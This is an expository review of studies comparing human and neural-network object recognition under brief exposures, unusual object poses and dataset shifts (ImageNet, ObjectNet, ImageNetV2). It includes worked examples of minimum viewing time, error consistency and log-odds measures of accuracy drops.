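An ordinary 60 Hz screen shows a new frame every 17 milliseconds, so the shortest exposure is a single frame. People need about 250 milliseconds to start moving their eyes, so only the longest exposure allows more than one look.

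The pattern in step 3 is a backward mask. Without it, the visual system could keep processing the picture after it disappears, and a short exposure would limit the viewer much less. (*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) also follows brief exposures with a mask, but for rotated objects.) Mayo and colleagues made each mask from the photograph itself. They used a Fourier transform to split it into waves of light and dark, shifted the waves by random amounts and recombined them. The result looks like structured noise with no recognisable object.

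Each worker saw 50 photographs per session, one from each class and half from each dataset, in random order. Seven workers saw each photograph at each exposure, giving 42 answers per photograph. After removing 229 faulty images, the team analysed 4,771, of which 2,356 came from ImageNet and 2,415 from ObjectNet. Since the same people labelled both sets in mixed order, differences between workers in skill, screen or attention can't cause a drop in accuracy between the datasets.

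### Minimum viewing time

The minimum viewing time (MVT) of an image is the shortest exposure at which most viewers name the object correctly, provided that most viewers also do so at every longer exposure. With seven viewers per exposure, "most" means at least four. An invented photograph of a coffee mug shows how this works:

| Exposure | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
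| Correct answers out of 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The mug's MVT is 150 milliseconds. Mayo and colleagues also use a finer difficulty score, which counts the wrong answers across all exposures. Workers got 19 of 42 answers wrong, so the mug's score is 19.

Guessing hardly affects these measures, since a random choice among 50 names is right only 2% of the time. The small number of viewers matters more. If one more worker had recognised the mug at 100 milliseconds, its MVT would be 100. If 60% of all workers would recognise an image at a given exposure, there is still a 29% chance that three or fewer in a group of seven would do so. MVT is therefore a rough measure for a single photograph but a much better one when averaged over hundreds.

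MVT is also coarse at the upper end, because the team tested no viewing times between 250 milliseconds and 10 seconds. An image with an MVT of 10 seconds may need only slightly more than 250 milliseconds, or it may need several seconds. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) gives some reason to think that this range matters, because its viewers recognised more tiny, barely recognisable image fragments with unlimited time than in two seconds.

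### How well people did

To check the online results, Mayo and colleagues brought 12 people into a laboratory and showed them 200 of the images on a fast gaming monitor. An experimenter made sure nothing distracted them. Three people saw each image at each of four exposure times.

People did better the longer they looked, both online and in the laboratory. At ten seconds, the laboratory viewers were almost always right, while the online workers were roughly 90% accurate. Mayo and colleagues attribute this gap to distraction at home. At 17 milliseconds, the laboratory viewers were about half as accurate as the online workers, probably because many home screens fade images in and out slowly and so show them for about twice the intended time. Recordings with high-speed cameras support this explanation. The two groups did not differ significantly at the exposures in between.

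The paper's main finding about people is that their difficulty scores are distributed similarly on the two datasets, with mostly easy images and few hard ones in both. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) had already reported, from an earlier stage of the experiment, that ObjectNet was not significantly harder for people. A small trial on COCO, another large collection of online photographs, also found mostly easy images, though the results covered only 340 of them.

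The similarity is not perfect, however. The paper's appendix lists the accuracy of dozens of models at each level of MVT, and the percentages imply the size of each group. For example, every accuracy for the easiest ImageNet group corresponds to a whole number of images out of 160. The table below adds up the group sizes to estimate how many images most online workers had recognised by each exposure time.

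| Exposure | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| 50 ms | 53% | 44% | 9 |
| 100 ms | 69% | 62% | 7 |
| 150 ms | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 250 ms | 85% | 79% | 7 |

The groups contain about 1,690 ImageNet images and 1,610 ObjectNet images, so they leave out almost a third of the 4,771. They may date from 2022, when the team had roughly 140,000 judgements, enough for about 3,300 images. If these images are typical, ObjectNet is a little harder for people at a glance. The difference at 250 milliseconds is about seven points, with a margin of error of under three. It compares the shares of images that most workers recognised, not the accuracy of individual answers, but it suggests that brief viewing makes ObjectNet images somewhat harder for people to recognise.

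With ten seconds to look, viewers made too few errors for such a drop to be likely. If the laboratory viewers had been right 98% of the time overall and had made all their errors on ObjectNet, the drop would have been four points. The laboratory sample was small, though, with about 100 images from each dataset.

### How models did on easy and hard images

Mayo and colleagues ran the models on the same cropped photographs. They first retrained all the models except CLIP on the 50 classes, so that the models chose from the same list as the people. CLIP is a family of networks that learned to match images with text. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ImageNet, then on ObjectNet, in per cent.

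| | MVT 17 ms | MVT 100 ms | MVT 10 s | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 → 80.3 | 85.2 → 62.9 | 64.7 → 27.0 | 87.1 → 60.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8 → 96.6 | 97.4 → 84.9 | 80.7 → 44.9 | 94.1 → 78.1 |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | 96.9 → 94.0 | 97.4 → 89.3 | 85.5 → 57.4 | 95.1 → 82.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 px) | 98.1 → 96.6 | 91.5 → 91.1 | 73.9 → 70.1 | 92.0 → 86.9 |

All four models do worse on the images that people need longer to recognise. For three of them, the drop in accuracy between the datasets also grows with difficulty. ResNet-50 loses 14 points on the easiest images and 38 on the hardest, while ViT-L/16 loses 2 and 36. Since most test images are easy, an average over all of them hides much of the drop on the hard ones.

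The model family that loses the least accuracy on hard images differs between the two datasets. On ImageNet, SWSL-ResNeXt-101, which was trained on a very large collection of loosely labelled photographs, loses 11 points between the easiest and hardest groups, while the CLIP model loses 24. On ObjectNet, the CLIP model loses about 27 points and SWSL-ResNeXt-101 about 37. CLIP also has by far the smallest drop in accuracy between the datasets.

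Mayo and colleagues focused mainly on how the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet changes as models grow. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the drop shrinks from 18 points to 8 on the easiest images but widens from 28 to 42 on the hardest, because the larger network improves much more on hard ImageNet photographs than on hard ObjectNet ones. From CLIP's ViT-B/32 to its ViT-L/14, the drop shrinks from 7 points to 1 on the easiest images and from 15 to 2 on the hardest. No other model family improved this clearly on the hard images.

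Part of CLIP's advantage may arise because every other model was retrained on ImageNet photographs of the 50 classes. This should raise their ImageNet scores more than their ObjectNet scores and so increase their drops. According to the paper, the retraining used parts of both the training and the validation set, while the human test used all 50 validation images of each class. If the retraining included some of the test images, the models' measured drops are too large. The models probably didn't memorise many test images, since ResNet-50 still misclassifies about a third of the hardest ImageNet group. The retraining also can't explain why ViT-L/16, which was retrained in the same way, loses so little accuracy on the easy images.

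The hard images are unlikely to have wrong labels, because an image counts as recognisable under MVT only if most workers gave the stored label. This removes most of the label errors that accumulate when researchers select images that models misclassify.

The same definition weakens one of the human results. Mayo and colleagues report that people, unlike models, show practically no gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on either easy or hard images. But they had sorted the images by the exposure at which most people recognised them, so images in the same group will have similar human accuracy whichever dataset they come from. The number of images from each dataset in each group is better evidence, because the sorting doesn't fix it in advance.

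The laboratory results are less circular, because other people had sorted the images by difficulty. The laboratory viewers were nearly perfect at ten seconds, even on the hardest images. If their 200 images included the usual share of hard ones, this result is based on about 100 answers.

### Which way the design biases the comparison

Cropping makes the task easier for both people and networks, but probably not equally. Networks gained 20 to 30 points when Borji showed them only the object. A person with ten seconds could have found the object in the full scene, so at that exposure cropping mainly helps the networks and makes the human lead look smaller. In a brief flash, cropping also helps people a great deal. Accuracy should also drop less from ImageNet to ObjectNet for both, because cropping removes some of the unusual background.

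The team used every ImageNet photograph of the 50 classes, but picked ObjectNet photographs at random only from those in which the cropped object was centred and clear. This selection makes ObjectNet easier, so it could hide part of the drop in accuracy for both humans and models. The seven-point difference at 250 milliseconds is more credible as a result, because the selection made a difference harder to find.

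Using distinct, familiar classes also raises accuracy, probably more for people than for models, because it leaves out the dog breeds. If people can recognise almost everything in ten seconds, a modest increase in difficulty may slow them down without lowering their accuracy.

The team removed 229 images, 144 from ImageNet and 85 from ObjectNet. Most of the stated reasons, such as wrong labels, bad crops and workers who saw the same image twice, have little to do with human ability. But the appendix also lists unrecognisable images, and removing those favours people. The effect on the drop in accuracy is small, since even if people had failed on all 85 ObjectNet images and none of the ImageNet ones, their accuracy on ObjectNet would be only 3.4 points lower.

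Slow home screens make online workers seem more accurate at the shortest exposures and make the MVT too low for many images. The effect is similar for both datasets, so it has little effect on the difference between them. But it makes the online 17-millisecond result a less reliable measure of how fast human vision is than the laboratory figure.

Inattention lowers the online workers' scores, which therefore understate how well people can do. It also slightly reduces the measured drop in human accuracy. If a tenth of all answers have nothing to do with the photograph, a true drop of seven points will appear as 6.3. Screening can help. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), which showed images on Mechanical Turk for between 25 milliseconds and two seconds, checked for workers who gave the same response to every image or repeated strings of responses. Mayo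 and colleagues do not report a check of this kind, but their laboratory test gives an idea of how much careless answers lowered the online scores.

Most of these choices make people and models look more alike, or make both drops smaller. They can't explain why a network loses 27 points while people lose about seven at a glance and very little with more time. But because of these choices, the experiment doesn't measure how quickly people find an object in a cluttered ObjectNet scene.

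### What makes an image hard for people

To find out why some images need more viewing time, Mayo and colleagues compared minimum viewing time (MVT) with 16 attributes that human annotators had recorded for ImageNet photographs, such as pose, lighting and partial views. They found no clear pattern. Annotators had marked pose as a distinctive feature in 21% of the images with an MVT of 17 milliseconds and in 23% of those with an MVT of 10 seconds. Few ImageNet photographs show very odd poses, so this doesn't show that pose has no effect. The team's impression was that hard images are atypical in many different ways.

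Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, object to difficulty scores of this type because they aren't tied to any attribute that people can understand. An MVT of 10 seconds doesn't show whether an image is hard because of shadow, occlusion or an unusual design. They instead use 36,000 generated images in which a single attribute gets harder in three steps, such as a dog in full view, a partly hidden dog and a dog with only its snout showing. Models usually failed the hard version before the easy one. These levels are easier to interpret than MVTs, but they are less directly linked to human vision because they come from descriptions written by GPT-4, an AI language model, and not from timing people.

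If a model could predict which images people find hard, researchers could estimate a dataset's difficulty without testing anyone. Mayo and colleagues tried three measures from a ResNet-50: how early in training it learned to classify an image, how many layers it needed to reach its final answer, and how small a change to the pixels would make it misclassify the image. All three were related to MVT, at least for images the network classified correctly. Together they sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy. The team describes this as above chance, which would be 33% for random guessing among three groups. However, about 48% of the images in the appendix's groups are in the short category, so always answering "short" would be about as accurate unless the team had balanced the categories.

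Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, report a better predictor of how hard an image is for people to recognise. They used a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, and took its score for the correct class before conversion to a probability. People made fewer errors on images with higher scores. When the team altered images to raise this score, people recognised them more often, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The team compared the score with earlier measures on its own task with 16 kinds of animal, so the comparison doesn't show how well the score would predict MVT for household objects.

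Two papers from 2026 used other measures of difficulty, and only one of the measures was related to human results. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people took longer over the shape comparisons that a network needed more layers to solve, similar to the 2023 result for layers. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) measured how similarly a group of vision networks represent each image. The representations were more alike for images that many networks labelled the same way, but this similarity was not significantly related to how recognisable people found an image.

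These measures can also mislead when used to compare ImageNet with ObjectNet. Mayo and colleagues point out that ObjectNet scores as much harder on model-based measures because it is harder for models. A researcher who relied on them would expect people to lose a lot of accuracy on ObjectNet too, but the timed test contradicted that assumption.

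## Testing people on objects in unusual poses

ObjectNet changes an object's rotation, background and camera viewpoint together, so its results can't show how much rotation alone lowers accuracy. A researcher with a 3D computer model of an object can turn the object and leave everything else the same. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, by Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, tested both people and models on pictures made this way. Earlier studies had mostly tested one or the other.

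### What earlier studies had found

People take longer to name an object the further it is from upright. Jolicoeur (1985) measured this with line drawings in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*. Practice made the delay much shorter, but only for the drawings people had practised on. In *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur found that objects are also harder to identify when they are turned in depth and look foreshortened, like a pencil pointing at the viewer.

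People probably don't mentally rotate an object upright before naming it, so mental rotation may not explain the delay. In *The influence of perceived rotary motion on the recognition of rotated objects*, Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson tested this with the illusion of turning that remains after someone has watched a rotating pattern. The illusion changed how fast people could judge whether an object would face left or right if it were upright, but not how fast they named the object.

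An ordinary image classifier spends the same time on every image, so an awkward pose can affect its accuracy but not its response time. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 detailed 3D models, mostly of vehicles, in random poses. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, named 83% of the ordinary views correctly, but only about 3% of the random poses of a typical object. The random poses also changed the object's position and distance, so rotation was not the only cause of the errors, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. The team describes many of the misclassified pictures as recognisable to people but reports no human accuracy.

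Alcorn and colleagues also trained a network on misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. The error rate was still 89% on seven other objects from the same classes, so the network had learned little about rotation in general.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of rotation better. They tested 38 networks on 17 objects, turning each object around one axis at a time and keeping its size fixed. On average, top-1 accuracy was 29.5 points lower on the rotated objects than on the same objects within 10 degrees of upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 points for the most robust network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 (EfficientNet for short), to 45.5 points for the least robust. Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees. Turning an object around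 all three axes at once lowered accuracy by another 6 to 16.5 points.

The networks lost much less accuracy on real objects that people had filmed while walking around them. On these objects, the networks scored an average of 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes, perhaps because people walking around an object rarely film it from its strangest angles. Abbas and Deny did not test any people, but they looked through EfficientNet's mistakes, such as labelling a cannon as a harp, and judged that a person would have avoided some of them.

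### How Ollikka and colleagues set up their test

Ollikka and colleagues downloaded 3D models of 51 kinds of object from ImageNet's list. They chose objects that have a clear upright position and look different from different sides, which ruled out pens and balls. EfficientNet also had to name the upright object correctly. The team then rendered each object in 180 random rotations on an empty background, ran EfficientNet on all of them, and kept up to three images per object:

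- the upright object;
- a rotated pose that EfficientNet named correctly;
- a rotated pose that EfficientNet got wrong.

EfficientNet named six of the objects correctly in all 180 rotations, so the set has 51 + 51 + 45 = 147 images.

Each image came with two possible answers, the correct name and a wrong one. If EfficientNet had misclassified the image, the wrong name was the label it had given. Otherwise, the wrong name was usually EfficientNet's second-ranked label, or a lower-ranked one if a non-specialist could not tell the second from the correct answer. For the acoustic guitar, the wrong name was "banjo" in the upright image, "plectrum" in the unusual pose that EfficientNet classified correctly and "whistle" in the one it misclassified.

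The 24 participants were students in Finland. Half of them saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A backward mask of flickering coloured squares followed each image, then the two names appeared and the participant picked one with no time limit. Each person saw each object in only one of its poses. Afterwards everyone went through the same images again, with the picture and both names on the screen until they answered. Answering took them two seconds on average.

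The team also tested five vision networks, all among the most robust in Abbas and Deny's study, and seven vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. A vision network's answer was whichever of the two names had the higher score. Six of the vision-language models received the image with a written question and the two names. The seventh, SigLIP, rated how well each name matched the image.

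### How much accuracy people and models lost

| | Upright | Rotated | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% | −0.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 9.6 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 20.4 |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% | 32.5 |
| SWAG (best of the five) | 100% | 70.1% | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% | 1.4 |
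| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 15.2 |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 31.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% | 46.4 |

A viewer who guesses gets half of these questions right, so a score of 67% shows much less recognition than the same score would on a test with many answer choices.

With unlimited time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones. Their few errors were probably accidental responses or misunderstandings of a word, as some of them reported. Given the spread of individual results, the true accuracy could still be up to about 1.6 points lower on rotated objects. Because scores were nearly perfect on both sets, the test also could not have detected a small increase in difficulty.

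The vision networks lost about a third of their accuracy. The artificial look of the pictures can't be the main reason, because the same five networks got between 91% and 100% right when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees.

The paper's original title was *Humans beat deep networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, given enough time*. The title still fits the results for the vision networks, but not for the two Gemini models, which came within about two points of human accuracy.

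### What a shorter look changes

When people saw the rotated images for 40 milliseconds, they identified 69.8% of them correctly, within three percentage points of the vision networks' average. GPT-4o did much better. An experiment with only this exposure time would have found no human advantage on rotated objects. People's accuracy would still have dropped less than the vision networks' between upright and rotated objects, because people also did worse on the upright ones.

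Ollikka and colleagues use this to explain why their result differs from that of Geirhos and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that networks were closing the gap with people on distorted photographs. People in that study saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The distortions also differed from unusual poses, because blur and changes of colour affect an object's surface more than its overall shape.

Most of the improvement on rotated objects came between 40 and 150 milliseconds. Both exposures are too short for a second look, so eye movements don't explain the improvement. The team suggests that the brain may need time to gather enough information, or that the mask may interrupt signals sent from later stages of the visual system back to earlier ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

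Many of the images that people got wrong at 40 milliseconds showed an object end-on, such as a corkscrew or a violin, which fits the older finding that foreshortening makes objects harder to identify. In others, the most informative part was hidden, such as the face of a watch. In a few difficult images, including one of a parachute, the object was only rotated in the plane of the picture.

### How the choice of poses affected the scores

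Almost half of the rotated images show poses that EfficientNet had misclassified. This makes the test harder for other networks, which tend to fail on the same images. The labels are reliable because the team knew which object it had rendered.

Ollikka and colleagues therefore also compared the results separately for the poses EfficientNet had recognised and those it had not. Some of the figures below are calculated from a model's average over the two groups and the gap between them.

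| | Poses EfficientNet got right | Poses EfficientNet got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 80% | 54% |
| SWAG | 82% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 95% |

Humans still outperform the vision networks when the poses that EfficientNet got wrong are left out, since the best of these networks reached only 82% on the rest. For GPT-4o, however, most of the gap comes from those poses.

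Poses that EfficientNet got right are not a neutral sample either. A strong network had already recognised each of them, so they are probably easier for networks than poses picked at random. Accuracy on random poses should lie somewhere between the two columns. Ollikka and colleagues take 14.5% as the share of random poses that EfficientNet fails on, from Abbas and Deny's study. With that weighting the five networks would average

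0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%,

and their drop would be about 23 points instead of 32.5. The share is probably too low for this experiment, because Abbas and Deny turned their objects around one axis at a time. If it were twice as high, the drop would be about 27 points.

The choice of objects may have added a little to the networks' drop in accuracy. EfficientNet had to be able to name every object when upright, and this helped other networks score almost perfectly on the upright images. The paper also doesn't explain how the team picked one pose from the many that qualified. If someone chose the poses by eye, those that people find unrecognisable may have been less likely to be included.

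### How the answer choices affected the scores

EfficientNet's wrong guesses are more likely to mislead networks that make similar mistakes than to mislead people. Someone who can't make out the guitar may still see that it isn't a whistle. The two names also give people a chance to reconsider what they saw. Ollikka and colleagues point out that vision-language models can do this too, because they receive the names along with the picture, whereas the vision networks compute their scores from the picture alone.

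The wrong names may have hidden part of the effect of rotation on people. A guitar is harder to tell from a banjo than from a whistle, so for this object the choice of names became easier as the pose became harder. In *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998), turning a picture impaired recognition more when the wrong answers looked like the object shown. Choosing from a longer list would also be harder than choosing between two names. *The effect of prior experience on recognition thresholds for plane-disoriented pictures* (1999) gave people 126 written names to choose from and found that rotation made recognition harder over a wide range of angles.

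The scoring was stricter for the vision-language models than for people. People had to press one of two keys, but a model could give an answer that was neither of the two names, which the team counted as wrong. This could help explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below chance. With a differently worded question, GPT-4o's accuracy on the poses that EfficientNet had misclassified rose from 76% to 78%, and Gemini's fell from 95% to 91%. Swapping the order of the two names made no difference.

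Ollikka and colleagues note that Gemini's training data may have included pictures of the 3D models, which were available online. This makes Gemini's high score harder to interpret, and Google has published too little about the data for anyone outside the company to check.

### Whether a first look at the images helped people

People had already seen every image once before the untimed test. The paper's statistics suggest that the 98.9% accuracy comes from the 12 people who had first seen the images for 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues expect the advantage from this earlier viewing to be negligible because the untimed task was so easy.

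The older experiments give some reason for doubt. Practice with an object reduces the effect of its orientation, and in naming experiments most of that reduction comes between the first and second time a person sees the object. The 1999 study with 126 names also found that experience with an object reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

The timed results limit how large this advantage can be. People were right on 88.4% of the rotated images on their first look, which lasted 150 milliseconds, and more time is unlikely to have made them worse. Without the preview, their untimed accuracy should therefore have been between 88.4% and 98.9%. Even the lower figure is 21 percentage points above the vision networks' average and higher than the accuracy of any vision-language model except the two Geminis. People clearly lose much less accuracy than the vision networks, but it is less certain that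 they lose none. Testing a new group of people with unlimited time would have settled this.

### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Two viewers can have the same accuracy but fail on different images. Researchers often compare the viewers' mistakes with a measure called error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced for this purpose in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It is the same as Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters.

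Two viewers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate viewers will often agree by chance, simply because each is right most of the time. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of agreement is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency shows how far the observed agreement exceeds this, relative to the most it could:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

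Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a network gets 70 right. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the images. If both are right on 62 images and both are wrong on 12, they agree on 74%, and κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / 0.38 ≈ 0.32. If they agreed on 62%, κ would be 0. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

Ollikka and colleagues calculated κ for the five vision networks and the people who had seen the images for 40 milliseconds. Each person had seen only a third of the images, so the team combined the answers of three people at a time to cover every rotated image. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than with people's (p = 0.0004).

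*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that low consistency between people and models in earlier work was partly due to large differences in accuracy. That explanation mostly doesn't apply here, because people and models were about equally accurate on the rotated images. The paper also shows that networks agreed with each other about as much as monkeys did (κ was 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys), so networks don't always agree unusually well.

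A bigger problem is that there were only 96 images, so κ for a single pair of viewers has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The p-value is also somewhat too low, because the test treats 30 pairs as independent although they all draw on the same five networks. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found similarly wide margins when it reanalysed the 2021 study of distorted photographs. It could not separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking, but people were still more consistent with each other than models were with people.

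Sorting the poses by whether EfficientNet succeeded also creates some agreement between the networks, because half of the images are hard for all of them. This would produce a κ of about 0.08 even if their errors were otherwise unrelated.

The two groups of poses give simpler evidence that people and networks fail on different images. The five networks did 26 points worse on the poses that EfficientNet had misclassified than on the ones it had recognised. People did not differ significantly between the two groups, even at 40 milliseconds.

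Ollikka and colleagues infer from individual images that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. All five networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people got it right. The networks did better than people on some pictures of a jellyfish. In a brief flash, people may have seen only a shape and colour that would also suit a lampshade, whereas the networks could use the fine pattern on the jellyfish's body. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that testing this properly would require changing an object's surface separately from its shape.

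### Matching objects without naming them

Names and answer choices matter less if people only have to decide which pictures show the same object. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with over 2,000 sets of three images. Two images in each set show one object from different viewpoints, and the third shows a different object. In most versions of the task, the viewer must find the odd one out. Some sets show familiar objects such as chairs and cars, and others show abstract shapes with no name.

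More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, they scored 78% on average. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. In a choice between three images, these scores correspond to about 85% and 63% of answers being correct.

The participants had only a few practice trials. For each network, the team trained a small classifier on other sets of the same type to decide whether two images matched, so the networks had more preparation for the task. People took longer on the sets that were hard for DINOv2, which is consistent with the naming experiment, where viewing time also mattered.

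Bonnen and colleagues tested a different ability than Ollikka and colleagues did. A person can match two views of an object without knowing what it is, or recognise a chair from behind without being able to tell it from a similar chair. People scored between 40% and 100% in different parts of the test. The test had no upright version for comparison, so the results show a difference in accuracy between people and networks, but not how much accuracy either loses when an object is turned.

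At least one network has since closed that gap. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* reports that VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9% on the same kind of task and scale, a difference that was not significant. VGGT was trained on sets of pictures of the same scene to estimate the camera's position and the distance to each point. It was not trained on the matching task.

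The large version of DINOv2, which VGGT uses for its first processing stage, scored 28.5% in this comparison. It had reached 40% in 2024 with the trained classifier, so part of the difference between the networks depends on how researchers read out their answers. But even 40% is less than half of VGGT's score. VGGT was the only one of four networks of its type to match people. It doesn't name objects, so its result doesn't apply directly to the naming test.

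### Newer vision-language models

The vision-language models that Ollikka and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Later papers have examined newer ones, but mostly on related tasks.

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested whether models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini could tell if an object in one picture appeared again in another. The only human evaluator got every answer right. The paper concludes that the models' vision is much less robust than people's, but one person's score is weak evidence of how well people in general would do.

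*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models on pairs of views of an object. On average, the models correctly judged whether the object had rotated in 87.8% of cases, and the strongest were almost perfect. They were much worse at judging how far it had turned. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity gave substantially better rough estimates of the angle than the models did, so that activity contained some information about the rotation that their answers did not reflect. Naming an object does not require judging its angle, though. The experiment with the turning illusion suggests that people name rotated objects without mentally turning them upright.

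*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) is closer to the naming test. It describes a method that converts an unusual view of an object into a more usual one before a model classifies it. On videos of real objects, the method corrected some errors made by OV-Seg, a model that labels the parts of an image. Evidently OV-Seg could recognise those objects, and only the viewpoint had caused the errors. The test used frames where OV-Seg had given the correct label a low probability, so the result doesn't show how much the method would help on ordinary views.

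Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 naming test with newer models, so the low scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not apply to their successors. The two Gemini models already came close to human accuracy on the same images.

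## Calculating the accuracy drop and comparing it fairly

People and models rarely have the same accuracy on the original images, which makes their drops hard to compare. In the expert test by Shankar and colleagues, one pair had nearly the same accuracy on the original ImageNet images, with Human D scoring 95.7% and the network FixRes 95.5%. On ImageNetV2, Human D scored 94.8% and FixRes 89.6%.

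### One person and one model that start level

In percentage points, Human D's drop is 95.7 − 94.8 = 0.9 and FixRes's is 95.5 − 89.6 = 5.9.

We can also compare error rates. Human D got 4.3% of the original images wrong and 5.2% of the new ones, a rate about 1.2 times as high. FixRes went from 4.5% to 10.4%, about 2.3 times as high.

Log-odds are less familiar but often more useful. If a viewer's accuracy is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Human D gave about 22 right answers per error on the original images and 18 on the new ones, so the log-odds fell by 0.20, from 3.10 to 2.90. FixRes went from 21 to fewer than 9, so its log-odds fell by 0.90.

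Each viewer labelled about 1,000 images from each set, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n images each, the approximate 95% margin of error of the drop is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

This gives 1.9 points for Human D and 2.3 for FixRes. FixRes's accuracy therefore clearly dropped, but Human D's true change could be anywhere from a gain of one point to a loss of nearly three.

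FixRes's accuracy dropped 5.0 points more than Human D's. If their errors were unrelated, the margin of error for this difference would be √(1.9² + 2.3²), or about 3 points, which gives a range of two to eight points. The true margin is probably a little smaller, because both labelled the same photographs and some of these are hard for everyone.

A test of this size can't show whether a trained person's accuracy stays the same on ImageNetV2 or drops by a point or two. To distinguish a drop of 0.9 points from zero, Human D would have needed to label about 4,300 images from each set, which is roughly 150 hours of work at the labelers' median pace. Averaging over the five labelers reduces the uncertainty less than it would if they had labeled different photographs. Their average drop of half a point has a margin of error between 0.9 and 1.9 points, depending on how much their errors overlap.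 These margins account only for the random choice of photographs, not for how much the result would change with five other people.

Sampling error is only one of the three parts into which Recht and colleagues split a model's measured drop:

measured drop = effect of tuning to the old images + true difference between the two sources + sampling error.

Nobody tuned the five people to the test images, so the first part of the drop should be close to zero for them. Their drop is therefore an estimate, subject to sampling error, of how much harder the new images are for a trained person.

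### When the measures disagree

All three measures agree on how Human D and FixRes compare because they started with the same accuracy. When starting accuracies differ, the choice of measure can change the ranking. The table applies the same calculations to the other scores published by Shankar and colleagues, except those of three people.

| | Original → new accuracy | Drop (points) | Errors multiplied by | Fall in log-odds |
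|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human D | 95.7% → 94.8% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Human E | 97.3% → 96.5% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% → 88.3% | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| FixRes | 95.5% → 89.6% | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% → 75.7% | 8.4 | 1.5 | 0.54 |

Of the three networks, ResNet-50 has the largest drop in points but the smallest drop in log-odds, because it made many errors to begin with. It is therefore unclear which network is the most robust. People drop less than the networks on both measures. Human E has the largest drop in log-odds of the five people, and it is half that of ResNet-50.

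A drop in percentage points shows how many extra mistakes to expect in 100 photographs. Log-odds are better for comparing viewers who start at different accuracies, because the same increase in difficulty can produce very different drops in points. Suppose a new set of images lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.5. A viewer who scored 50% would fall to about 38%, a loss of 12 points. A viewer at 95% would lose three points, and one at 99% would lose only 0.6.

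People usually start close to 100% on everyday objects, so comparing accuracy drops in percentage points tends to favour them. This matters little for Human D and FixRes, but it matters a good deal when comparing a person who scores 98% with a network that scores 87%.

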